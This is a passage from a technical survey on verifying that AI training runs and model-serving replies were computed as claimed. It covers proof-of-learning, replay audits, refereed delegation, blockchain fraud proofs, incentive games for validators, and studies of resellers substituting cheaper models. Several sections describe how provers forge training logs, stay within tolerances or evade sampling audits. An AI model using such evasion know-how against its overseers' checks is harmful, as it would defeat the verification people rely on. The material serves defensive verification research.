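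The new tests add as little as 1.3 percent to the original run's computation. That figure includes the hashing and the error measurements on a 1 percent sample, but not any re-running. Choi and colleagues describe the tests as heuristics that are "not provably robust" and invite others to break them. The seed has to exist before training starts, so the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data as it trains.

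### Which segments to re-run

In both schemes, the verifier checks the segments that look most suspicious, but the prover supplies the log and may know what the verifier looks for. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured how much this targeting helps. They studied fine-tuning, in which a provider trains an existing model further on a customer's data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

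The provider reports the error and the size of the update at every step and commits to these reports before the verifier chooses which steps to re-run. The verifier ranks the steps by how unusual their reports look. It takes 80 percent of its picks from the most unusual 15 percent and draws the rest at random from the others.

Targeting worked well against one kind of cheating and badly against another. Xia and colleagues altered five steps in 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they quadrupled the size of the adjustments, 19 targeted picks gave a 90 percent chance of hitting an altered step, compared with 74 purely random picks. When they skipped the updates, the targeted method needed 92 picks in two runs and 33 in the third. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, targeting made the audit 49 or 67 percent faster for the altered adjustments, depending on how many there were, and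 38 percent slower for the skipped updates. Xia and colleagues chose the number of picks by looking at which steps they had altered, which a real verifier couldn't do. They leave the problem of provers who falsify their reports to future work.

Nguyen and colleagues found that reported statistics were little help in detecting one kind of forgery. They trained small models and fabricated part of each log by copying genuine statistics and adding a little noise. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the three anomaly detectors they tested picked out the fabricated one at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

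Re-running random segments worked much better, roughly matching the formula for spot checks. With a tenth of the run fabricated and ten segments checked, the formula gives a forger at most a 35 percent chance of passing, and between 31 and 49 percent of the forgeries passed, depending on the type of model. With half the run fabricated, none passed. For a 95 percent chance of catching a run that is one-tenth fabricated, the verifier needs to check 29 segments. In one case, a partly fabricated segment passed because noisy GPU operations required a wide tolerance.

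SciCheck is more a test of the principle than a practical scheme for language models. The tested models had at most 500,000 parameters, and the forger didn't adapt to the re-run. The verifier also trains its own reference model, so checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training.

When only one or two segments are false, re-running random segments seldom catches them, so Baker and colleagues prefer to check every segment with tests that take little compute, like the memorization test. A careful verifier would do both, running these tests on every segment and re-running the segments they flag, plus some random ones that the prover can't predict.

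### Checking fine-tuning across different chips

Proof-of-learning reduces the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance, which can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead and examines the full distribution of differences. It also covers fine-tuning by an outside provider and lets the provider and the verifiers use different GPUs.

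Before the work starts, the customer publishes the model, the data, the settings, the order of the batches and a limit on acceptable differences. To set the limit, someone runs the same honest training on several types of GPU (the tests used nine from Nvidia and one from AMD) and records how far the gradients differ at the 1st percentile, the 2nd, the 5th and so on up to the 100th. The system triples these values as a safety margin.

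The provider saves the training state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps. It commits to these states by putting their Merkle root on a blockchain, which prevents later changes. Each interval starts exactly where the previous one ended. The first state has to match the customer's model, and the last has to match the model the provider delivers. A random number generated after the commitment then determines which intervals are checked.

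Each member of a committee re-runs the chosen intervals. For each interval, the member computes two gradients on the same batch of data, one at the weights from its own re-run and one at the provider's weights. If the difference between the gradients exceeds the boundary at any percentile, the member rejects the interval. The provider gets paid only if all the chosen intervals pass. Otherwise, it also loses some or all of its deposit.

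Honest work rarely failed the check. In tests on four kinds of model, the boundary, before it was tripled, rejected at most 0.43 percent of 3,000 honest steps. When Su and colleagues reused a tripled boundary on a different dataset, the false rejection rate reached 1.1 percent.

They then tried four shortcuts, such as using only part of each batch or computing at a lower precision than declared. The system rejected every interval that contained one. They also simulated an adaptive provider that knows the boundary, stays just inside it, and tries to change the model's answers to 100 chosen inputs. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, this provider succeeded on 86 percent of the inputs without a check and on none under OVIG.

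| Steps between saved states | Success under a proof-of-learning distance check | Success under OVIG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

These figures are for Qwen3-4B. A simplified version of the memorization test from proof-of-training-data stopped none of the successful changes, so the success rate stayed at 86 percent. Su and colleagues built the rival checks themselves and did not reproduce the full systems, so the comparison is evidence only about the individual tests. It shows that a distance check gets much weaker as the gap between checkpoints grows, and a wide gap is needed to keep storage practical.

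The guarantee assumes that the provider controls its own machines and knows all the rules but can't predict the picks. It also assumes that most of the committee and whoever sets the boundary are honest. Su and colleagues claim to detect only cheating that shows up in the gradients, and they exclude tampering with the optimizer state.

For a run of a million steps, with a committee of five and 5 percent of the intervals checked, the system adds 14.3 percent to the computation. Saving the state every 2,000 steps takes 46 GiB, while saving it at every step would take 90.6 TiB. But the provider in this example trains only 24.9 million of the model's weights, less than 1 percent. Training all 4 billion would take about 7 TiB on the same schedule.

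At these settings the committee checks 25 of the 500 intervals, so a provider who falsifies just one has a 95 percent chance of not being caught. The deposit is meant to deter this. Su and colleagues calculate that it should be about $490 if the committee checks 5 percent of the intervals and about $2,440 if it checks 1 percent. This suits a cloud company that cares about money, but a government that wants to hide what it trained would hardly notice the loss, so a treaty inspector would have to check far more of the run.

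### Replaying a run exactly

Requiring an exact match prevents the prover from hiding changes within an error tolerance. Xia and colleagues get exact matches by using deterministic GPU settings and giving the verifier the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. Their verifier reproduced all 2,100 steps it re-ran, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, training took 13.4 to 49.9 percent longer, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the deterministic settings, while hashing and record-keeping added less than 1 percent.

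In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, researchers planted three false entries in a 100-step run and had the verifier draw ten steps at random. It found a false entry on its eighth pick, after re-running 34 steps. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, since even a small sample is a large share of the work in a run this short.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the need for matching hardware and covered a whole pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They work at Gensyn, the company behind the RepOps library described earlier. The new version of RepOps also supports 8-bit and 16-bit formats and makes GPUs across a cluster add up their results in a fixed order.

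They used it to train a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can replay a step on a single machine by computing each of the 48 GPUs' shares in turn, and the result must match the published hash bit for bit. The machine can be an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the list of files, so it doesn't change with the number of GPUs.

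Well-optimised PyTorch software processed tokens about 5 times as fast as this run did on the same 48 GPUs, excluding the time the run spent on hashing, which was 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. The run lasted 29.5 days, and the PyTorch version would have needed about four. Donaghy and colleagues say that the slowdown and limited resources led them to train on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Their model scored lower on average across a set of standard tests (25.4 against 31.9).

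Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about two and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the work among many volunteers. For most of the run, a volunteer with an H100 would need about 25 hours to get from one published checkpoint to the next, and there are about 810 such stretches. If volunteers covered all of them, the audit would detect even a single undeclared document, which none of the sampling methods can guarantee. The audit would depend on the volunteers reporting truthfully. It would also depend on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary, so a second, independent implementation would make the result more convincing.

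### What the verifier must be given

Apart from the hash-based checks, every method here needs the training data for the chosen segments, the checkpoints at their ends, the code and settings, and suitable hardware. A verifier can see a much larger share of the data than the share of the training it repeats. Jia and colleagues calculate that a verifier who re-runs a fraction r of each of E epochs sees a fraction 1 − (1 − r)^E of the data, assuming that every data point is equally likely to come up. For their image classifiers, re-running 12 of the 390 steps in every epoch repeats 3 percent of the training but reveals 99.8 percent of the images. Language models usually go through most of their text about once, so the share of the data the verifier sees is roughly the share of the training it re-runs.

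Developers have good reasons to resist these checks. Choi and colleagues list training data, weights and code as confidential information that their protocol would expose. Donaghy and colleagues note that even companies that release their weights keep some of their data and methods secret. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as valuable as the finished model, so a developer who hands one over has to trust the verifier's security as much as its own.

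Shavit's proposed trusted cluster would limit what leaks out. Jia and colleagues suggest a cryptographic protocol that would let the verifier compute on data it can't read, though this takes more computing. Proofs of training could avoid disclosure altogether, but they take far more computing than a re-run. OVIG offers no privacy for the data it opens. Disclosure matters less in outsourced fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the data and receives the weights anyway, and that may be one reason recent schemes focus on it.

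Lack of hardware can be as much of an obstacle as secrecy. The verifier needs enough computing power to repeat a segment, and may have nothing comparable to the thousands of specialised chips used for a large run. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask the prover to repeat a chosen segment on the prover's own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then choose one of the resulting shorter segments, and the two would continue this way until a segment was small enough for the verifier to repeat.

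| Scheme | Largest model tested | Extra computing | What the verifier needs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | ResNet-50, an image classifier | Verifier repeats a chosen share of the steps | Data, checkpoints, settings | Little on its own, since a false log can cost less than training |
| Proof-of-training-data | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any re-runs | Data, checkpoints, code, hardware able to repeat segments | Log passes heuristic tests that can miss small additions of data |
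| SciCheck | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times one training run | Data, chosen checkpoints, training statistics | Large fabricated parts are unlikely, with a stated probability |
| OVIG | Model of about 4 billion weights, with up to about 1 billion of them trained in honest runs | 14.3%, with 24.9 million trained weights and 5% of intervals checked | Data, chosen checkpoints; GPUs may differ | No visible cheating in the checked intervals, if most of the committee is honest |
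| ReplayAudit | 14 billion parameters, of which LoRA trains few | 13 to 50% slower training at 7 billion parameters, plus re-runs | Data, checkpoints, same GPU type and software | Exact match in the checked intervals |
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion parameters | Training about 5 times slower, plus hashing and re-runs | Public data, code and checkpoints; many kinds of computer | Exact match in every step that someone replays |

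## Settling a disagreement between two providers' results

Re-running even one stretch of a large training run takes hardware that many verifiers don't have. A client with an ordinary computer can instead give the same job to two or more providers and compare their answers. If the answers match, the client accepts them. If they differ, then in refereed delegation a referee, often the client itself, works out who is wrong by computing only one small piece of the job.

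### Finding the first difference

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, designed the method for ordinary computer programs. A program passes through a sequence of states, where a state is everything in the machine's memory at one moment. Two providers that run the same program on the same input start in the same state. If they finish in different states, there must be a step that they started in the same state and ended in different ones. Only one outcome of that step can be correct, so the referee runs it to see who was wrong.

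To find the first step where two providers disagree, the referee asks each for a hash of its state halfway through the program. If the hashes match, the providers diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee then repeats the comparison within that half, so a program with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The hashes are Merkle roots, so a provider can show the referee the few memory cells that the disputed step uses without sending all of its memory.

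The client gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest, because a referee recomputes the disputed step. Under a majority vote, four providers who agree on a wrong answer would outvote a fifth who is right. The protocol relies only on a secure hash function and works for any program that runs in a feasible time. Canetti and his co-authors also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and ran it on cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that needs only one round of messages but covers only certain highly parallel computations.

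The guarantee fails if every provider is dishonest. Arun and colleagues point out that if the dishonest providers disagree, the referee can expose all but one of them and then accepts the last one's wrong result. If they agree, the referee never gets involved. The client therefore has to choose providers who are unlikely to collude or share a fault. Two companies renting machines in the same data centre might do either.

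### Verde's two phases

The 2011 protocol suits programs that run one instruction at a time, but a neural network's state can take up many gigabytes, and each training step spreads its work over thousands of GPU cores. Arun and colleagues designed Verde for this case. It first finds the training step where two providers diverged, then the operator within that step (a single operation such as a matrix multiplication).

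Hashing the state after every step would be slow. On an Apple M3 chip, hashing the weights and optimizer state took about 2.5 seconds for a model with a billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. At 15 seconds each, the hashes for an 8,000-step run would take 33 hours. Verde's providers therefore save only a few checkpoints during training, and later add more closely spaced ones within the disputed part of the run.

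Suppose two providers each train for 8,000 steps and save 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. They send the referee the hashes of these checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. The providers then re-run the 400 steps before it and hash their state every 20 steps. The referee again finds the first difference, and the providers re-run the 20 steps before it, hashing after each one.

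| Round | Steps each provider re-runs | Spacing of the hashes | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 steps | 400 steps |
| 2 | 400 | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 3 | 20 | 1 step | 1 step |

Each provider re-runs 420 steps, or 5.25 percent of the run, and sends 60 hashes, totaling less than 2 kilobytes. Halving the disputed range of steps each time would have taken 13 rounds.

With N checkpoints per level, the share of training that must be re-run is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on, which is about 5 percent for N = 20 and about 1 percent for N = 100. Saving more checkpoints takes more storage. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 GB in a 32-bit format, so 20 copies need 640 GB and 100 copies need 3.2 TB. The optimizer state is twice as large as the weights, so including it would triple both figures.

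After the first phase, the providers agree on the state before the disputed step but disagree on the state after it. To run the step itself, the referee would have to download the checkpoint and hold it in memory with everything else the step needs. Verde avoids this by treating the step as a graph of operators covering the forward pass, backward pass and weight update. For each operator, a provider records the operation, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. It then sends the referee a hash of each record, in a fixed order.

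The referee first checks that these hashes produce the Merkle root the provider gave for this step in the first phase. It then finds the first record that differs and asks both providers to open it. The two records can differ in three ways.

- If they name different operations or connections, the referee looks at the model's specification to see which is right.
- If they show different inputs, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that the input belongs to the agreed checkpoint, or compares it with the agreed output of an earlier operator.
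- If the operation and inputs are the same but the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operator.

Only the last case takes significant computation, and it needs about a hundredth of the resources of running the model. If a single operator is still too large for the referee to run, the providers can split it further. The largest multiplication in a typical language model can be split into pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory.

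Two providers do the job, so the client pays for at least twice the computing. Verde also needs RepOps, and with the 67 percent slowdown measured on an A100 GPU, two training runs take about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run, before any dispute. Cryptographic proofs take far more, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times the computing needed to run the program or more. A customer who outsources a small fine-tuning job might accept a threefold bill, but even doubling the computing for a company's largest run means finding a second cluster of the same size.

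### Fraud proofs

The client in Verde always pays for a second run, even if everyone is honest. Systems with fraud proofs try to avoid that cost. One provider posts a result, and others re-run the job only if they want to challenge it. A fraud proof is evidence that a specific step of a posted result is wrong.

The idea spread through blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers. Each computer repeats every calculation, so computing on a blockchain is very expensive. Conway, So and colleagues (2024) report in *opML* that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 integer matrices on Ethereum, a large blockchain, would use over 3 billion units of "gas", its measure of computation. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), a whole block of transactions could use only 30 million at the time. The blockchain can therefore be used to settle a dispute about a large computation,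 but not to run the whole computation.

The details vary, but most systems follow the same procedure:

1. The provider does the job elsewhere, posts the result on the blockchain and puts down a deposit.
2. During a challenge period, anyone who re-runs the job and gets a different result can put down a deposit and object.
3. The two sides search for the first step on which they disagree, as in refereed delegation. A side that doesn't answer in time loses.
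4. A program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, carries out the disputed step and takes the loser's deposit.

If nobody objects in time, the result becomes final.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) described such a system, Truebit, in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. Optimistic rollups now use the same approach for payments. They process transactions outside Ethereum, post the results there and treat them as correct unless someone proves otherwise. Arbitrum, one of these rollups, typically allows 6.4 days for challenges. A challenger needs only a fraction of that to re-run the work, but a cheat might keep the challenge off the blockchain for a while. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* studies this problem for BoLD, the dispute system Arbitrum adopted in February 2025. An honest party may have to post about 60 transactions in one dispute, and an attacker who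 got a false claim confirmed could take about $10 billion in assets. *Stage 1 update*, a post on the forum of the monitoring site L2BEAT, argues that five days is a comfortable minimum for some rollups, allowing one day for attempts to buy up blockchain space and four for network failures.

Conway and colleagues' system, opML, applies fraud proofs to AI models. It first searches for the disputed operator, which both sides can compute on a GPU. It then breaks that operator into simple machine instructions and searches again, until the contract has only one instruction to run. opML ran a language model with 7 billion parameters on an ordinary computer with 32 GB of memory. To get identical results on different machines, it uses fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point, or does floating-point arithmetic in software. Fixed-point numbers can slightly reduce accuracy.

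For a provider that does not want to change its arithmetic, *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows ordinary GPU software and judges disputes by a tolerance. It sets the tolerance by running the model beforehand on several types of GPU and recording how much honest results differ for each operator. A challenger objects only if the provider's result falls outside the tolerance. The provider then divides the model into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each, and the challenger names the first part that is out of bounds. They repeat this on the named part until one operator is left.

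A theoretical limit on rounding errors settles some of these final disputes with little computation, but it is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the recorded differences. In close cases, a small committee recomputes the operator and votes. Yao and colleagues tested the scheme on four models and four types of GPU. Under the recorded limits, no honest result failed and none of their attempts to tamper with a model's answer succeeded. Under the theoretical limit alone, up to 2.4 percent of the attempts succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The scheme added about 0.3 percent to that model's response time. It gives up part of the original guarantee, because tolerance disputes that go to the committee are settled correctly only if most of its members are honest.

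Fraud proofs don't have to delay the reply. In TAO, the provider sends its answer immediately and receives payment after the challenge period. But a challenger has to run the model, so this is easiest with open-weight models. The operator of a closed model would have to give an outside challenger access to the model.

### Why nobody may be checking

Conway and colleagues argue that opML is very safe because it needs only one honest validator, meaning someone who re-runs jobs and challenges false results. If each of ten validators has a 50 percent chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. This calculation assumes that whether one validator is malicious is independent of the others, which is doubtful if one company runs several of them. The argument also assumes that an honest validator actually does the checking, but Teutsch and Reitwießner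 consider it unrealistic to expect anyone to spend computing on this without pay.

Checking costs money, and a validator who expects every result to be right gains nothing from it. But if nobody checks, providers can cheat without being caught. This is the verifier's dilemma, and Truebit traces the study of this problem on Ethereum to a 2015 paper by Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena. Conway and colleagues describe it as a game between one provider and one validator. Doing the computation costs either of them C. If a false result goes uncaught, the provider gains B and the validator loses L. If the validator catches it, the provider loses its deposit S and the validator earns a reward R.

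| | Provider cheats | Provider is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Validator checks | Validator R − C, provider −S | Validator −C, provider −C |
| Validator doesn't check | Validator −L, provider B | Validator 0, provider −C |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the provider is always honest, the validator stops checking. The provider then does better by cheating, so the validator starts checking again. The game is stable only when both sides choose at random. The provider cheats with probability C / (R + L), which makes checking and not checking equally good for the validator. The validator checks with probability (B + C) / (B + S), which makes cheating and honesty equally good for the provider.

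For example, suppose a check costs $1, the reward is $90, the loss from an unnoticed false result is $10, the gain from cheating is $4 and the deposit is $96. The provider then cheats 1 percent of the time and the validator checks 5 percent of the time, so nearly all false results go unnoticed. A larger deposit doesn't make cheating rarer, because the deposit, S, doesn't appear in the formula for how often the provider cheats. With a deposit of $996, the validator would check only 0.5 percent of the time, and the provider would still cheat 1 percent of the time. Cheating becomes rarer if checks get cheaper or if validators have more to gain from catching it. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) uses a different model and reaches the same general conclusion, that the rules don't make honest behaviour the best choice even with one provider and one validator.

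Truebit plants errors to give validators a reason to check results. In about one in a thousand tasks, chosen at random, it requires the provider to post a wrong answer, and a validator who reports it wins a jackpot. If a check costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000 to make checking worthwhile. Customers fund the jackpot through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of the task. Hiring a second provider for every task would be cheaper.

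opML tests whether validators have done the work, using a scheme from *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023). The provider first posts only a hash of its result combined with its own address on the blockchain. Each validator combines the result with its own address and hashes that. If the hash is below a certain threshold, the validator has to respond. Nobody can tell whether they have to respond without knowing the result, and a validator who wrongly stays silent pays a penalty G.

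If a validator has to respond with probability q and faces a penalty G for skipping the work, skipping costs it q × G on average. When that is more than C, the cost of checking, the validator always does better by checking, and a provider who knows this has no reason to cheat. Conway and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-token reply from GPT-3.5, which costs about $0.001 to compute. A penalty of $1 and a probability of 0.1 percent are just about enough to make checking worthwhile. Fees and interest on the deposit come to $0.002 per reply, twice the cost of the computation. Every validator also computes every reply, so ten validators bring the total computation to eleven times what the provider does alone. *Looking for Attention* (2025) develops a similar random test for rollups and finds that it can keep validators attentive even when the source of randomness is weak.

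### Random audits and penalties

A system can also order and pay for the checks itself. Zhang and Wang (2024) propose this in *Proof of Sampling* for networks in which many small providers run AI models. After a provider answers, the system gives the same input to a second provider with probability p. If the two results match, both providers earn the fee R. If they don't, the other members of the network vote, and a provider that a two-thirds majority judges wrong loses a deposit S.

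Let C be the cost of computing the answer and r the share of the network that a cheat controls. Zhang and Wang prove that honesty is the only stable outcome if

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

Let p be the probability that the system re-runs a reply. If the computing cost is $1, the fee is $2, the deposit is $98 and the cheat controls 10 percent of the network, p must be above 1/90, or about 1.1 percent. The system therefore re-runs about one reply in 90, while Verde repeats every job. If the cheat controls half the network, p must be above 2 percent.

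The proof assumes that providers care only about money and do not collude beyond the share r, that the system can take the deposit, and that the vote reaches the right verdict. It also assumes that two providers who cheat separately never produce matching results, though they might if both used the same smaller model. Finally, the formula assumes that a cheating provider gains nothing beyond the fee and the computing it saves. That is reasonable for an operator who quietly serves a cheaper model, but not for someone who profits from the false answer itself.

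Adding an outside gain V to Zhang and Wang's theorem gives

p > (C + V) / ((1 − r)(R + S + V)).

In the example above, an outside gain of $50 raises the required audit rate from 1.1 to 38 percent. A gain of $1,000 raises it above 100 percent. At that point even auditing every reply wouldn't make honesty the better choice, because one audit in ten goes to an ally of the cheat.

Providers also back thousands of replies with a single deposit, which weakens the deterrent. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that uses deposits this way. Small random groups re-run some replies as a light check, and in a formal dispute a committee repeats the computation and can take the provider's deposit. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, studied penalties that take only part of the deposit. Suppose cheating on one reply saves $2, the deposit is $1,000,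 each penalty takes 20 percent of what remains, and the system audits 1 percent of replies. The expected penalty for cheating on one reply is then $2, which cancels out the saving. After the provider is caught once, the deposit is $800 and the expected penalty is $1.60, so cheating becomes profitable on average.

At these settings, raising the initial deposit by about 4 percent removes this advantage for a provider who expects to stay about 20 days, but the increase needed grows without limit as the expected stay gets longer. Taking the whole deposit at the first offence would also remove the advantage, but it would ruin an honest provider over one faulty audit. Shang and colleagues estimate that a provider who always cheated would earn 1.5 to 8.2 percent more than an honest one in the three services they examined, including EigenAI. These figures come from a model with estimated prices and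 don't show that anyone has cheated. They propose adjusting audits and penalties to a provider's record and releasing deposits gradually, which cut the cheat's gain by 31 to 54 percent in simulations.

Part of a penalty can also go to the cheat's allies if they are among the challengers who share the reward. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask when a system can cover honest challengers' costs and still make the cheat lose a set share of its deposit. They show that if only one challenger can win the reward, this is either impossible or possible only with a limited number of challengers.

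When all successful challengers share the reward, it can cover their costs and still leave a cheating provider with a large loss. Suppose the deposit is $10,000 and 20 challengers each spend up to $100. The reward must then be at least 20 percent of the deposit for them all to break even. If 40 percent of the challengers might be the cheat's allies, and the cheat must lose at least 80 percent of its deposit, the reward can't exceed 50 percent, because the allies could return their share to the cheat. The system can pay out any amount between these limits and destroys the rest. With 60 challengers, the minimum would be 60 percent, which is above the maximum, so the system would need a larger deposit.

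### Whether the argument carries over to developers and states

Teutsch and Reitwießner assume that attackers have limited money and cheat only when it pays. This assumption fits a small company that rents out GPUs, which gains a fraction of a cent from each false reply and can put down a deposit many times larger. It fits a frontier developer less well, because a model trained in breach of a rule might be worth billions. It fits a state even less. No obvious sum would deter a government that wants a military advantage, and it seems unlikely to hand a deposit to a body that could seize it.

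Enforcement also differs, because a smart contract already holds the deposit and takes it within days, while a regulator usually has to prove its case in court first. A developer could therefore discount the fine for the chance of winning or for years of delay. A regulator could ask for a deposit in advance, but the deposit would still have to be sized to the outside gain in the formula above. If the gain is $1 billion, a deposit of $10 million deters little, whatever the audit rate.

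However, the search for the disputed step doesn't depend on money. It exposes a false result whenever someone honest has re-run the job, whatever the cheat stood to gain. The verifier's dilemma may also be weaker between states than on a blockchain, because a rival government has its own reasons to look for violations and doesn't need to be paid a jackpot.

Refereed delegation could help a state convince others that a rival's training record is false. If the rival blames the inspectors' computers, outsiders have no easy way to tell who is right. A referee could narrow the dispute to a single matrix multiplication, which any neutral country could repeat on one machine. Both sides would have to use software that gives identical results, and the inspectors would need the data and checkpoints. Shavit's proposed cluster, which both sides would trust, would give inspectors that access. Repeating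 a whole frontier run there would take a cluster as large as the original, so inspectors would more likely re-run random segments and use the referee only for those. These checks would not help with undeclared runs.

### Using rival provers to compare models

Refereed delegation settles whether someone ran an agreed program correctly. A client might also want to know which of two finished models is more accurate, without trusting either seller's figures. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026; first released in October 2025) extends the method to this question. The client gets help from two competing provers, one of whom is honest.

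One example is a client comparing two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction may mean making the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them, so the client wants to run as few experiments as possible. If one model is wrong on 1 input in a million and the other on 2 in a million, testing them on random inputs would take millions of experiments to show a difference.

The protocol compares the two models only on inputs where their answers differ. If they never err on the same input and each question has two possible answers, the better model is wrong on a third of those inputs and the worse one on two thirds, so a sample of about a hundred would almost always show which is better. These inputs are too rare for the client to find alone, so the provers find them, and the protocol lets the client confirm that the sample is fair.

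The provers also report the correct answer for each input in the sample. If they disagree on one, the client runs the experiment for that input, learns which prover was lying, and relies on the other from then on, so the whole comparison takes at most one experiment. In the simplest setting, the error rate of the model the client picks is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, apart from a small chance of failure. The sample size grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many inputs. With only one prover, the client would need the correct answer for almost every possible input to get the same precision.

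Only the client saves work. If the provers can examine the models only by querying them, their work can grow exponentially with the length of the input, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol of this kind avoids this. Also allowing a small fixed error greatly reduces the provers' work, but the client then can't tell two very accurate models apart.

The guarantee also assumes that one prover follows the rules. Canetti and colleagues think it often holds even when both provers are self-interested, if their goals are opposed. As evidence, they cite the use of refereed delegation in systems that pay people to tell the truth, but they don't prove the claim. Two companies that each promote their own model already have opposed goals, but a client comparing two models from the same company would have to find a rival prover elsewhere.

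## Checking an AI service's replies by re-running or testing them

The protocols for settling disputes work only if providers agree to take part. A customer of an ordinary AI service usually has access only to the replies and, for an open-weight model, the weights.

### How often the named model isn't the one served

Customers who buy through a reseller can't see where their requests go next, so resellers are an obvious place to look for model substitution. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in regions where the official services don't sell, without disclosing where their access comes from. Starting from the code published with papers at two 2024 conferences, they found 17 of these resellers, which 187 research papers had used. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers,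 for a total of 24 endpoints, each an address that serves one named model. They ran a fingerprint check on each endpoint, comparing its answers to a set of questions with those of known models, and 11 of the 24 failed. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

When Zhang and colleagues tried the check on six endpoints whose true models they knew, it wrongly failed honest endpoints 3 percent of the time and missed substitutes 5 percent of the time. At that 3 percent rate, chance would account for about one of the 11 failures. Some failures don't look like cost-cutting, since one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Endpoints that passed could still give worse answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered only about 37 percent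 of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for the official API.

Later audits found similar problems. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which sell many companies' models through one interface. Their paper, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, reports undisclosed model substitutions, lost conversation history and bills that didn't match the published prices.

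Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of two current models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For each model they chose 25 questions that it usually gets right and that at least two cheaper models usually get wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price differed noticeably in accuracy from the official API on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. One cheap reseller's Claude Opus 5 got 70 percent of its answers right, compared with 99 percent for the official service.

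The link with price is only suggestive. A difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, and the 20 resellers were not a random sample. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 reseller-model pairs gained or lost a flag, although six resellers were flagged both times. A drop in accuracy can also have other causes, such as instructions a reseller adds to each request.

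Companies that host open-weight models deviate too, often with no intent to deceive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) found that 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models gave replies that differed statistically from those of the original weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared 34 pairs of providers, each pair serving the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers differed more from each other than the most similar 5 percent of pairs of different models did. Compression, different serving software and bugs can cause such gaps. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic took weeks to discover a bug in its own service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. None of these studies sampled services at random, so their rates apply only to the services they tested.

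### Re-running a reply with the same seed

A verifier who has the weights and the seed can check a reply token by token. Token-DiFR, a method for this from Karvonen and colleagues, relies on the way most serving software picks tokens. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to the model's score ℓᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the highest total, ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ. The seed determines the noise, so anyone with the same weights, settings and seed should pick the same tokens, apart from rounding differences.

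The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the reply. The verifier then adds the noise to the scores and compares its own pick at each position with the token in the reply.

| Token | Model's score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
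| grey | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| clear | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The verifier picks "grey". If the reply also has "grey", the gap is 0. If the reply has "blue", the gap is 0.1, which rounding on another chip might explain. If it has "clear", the gap is 2.3, which is too large for rounding to explain.

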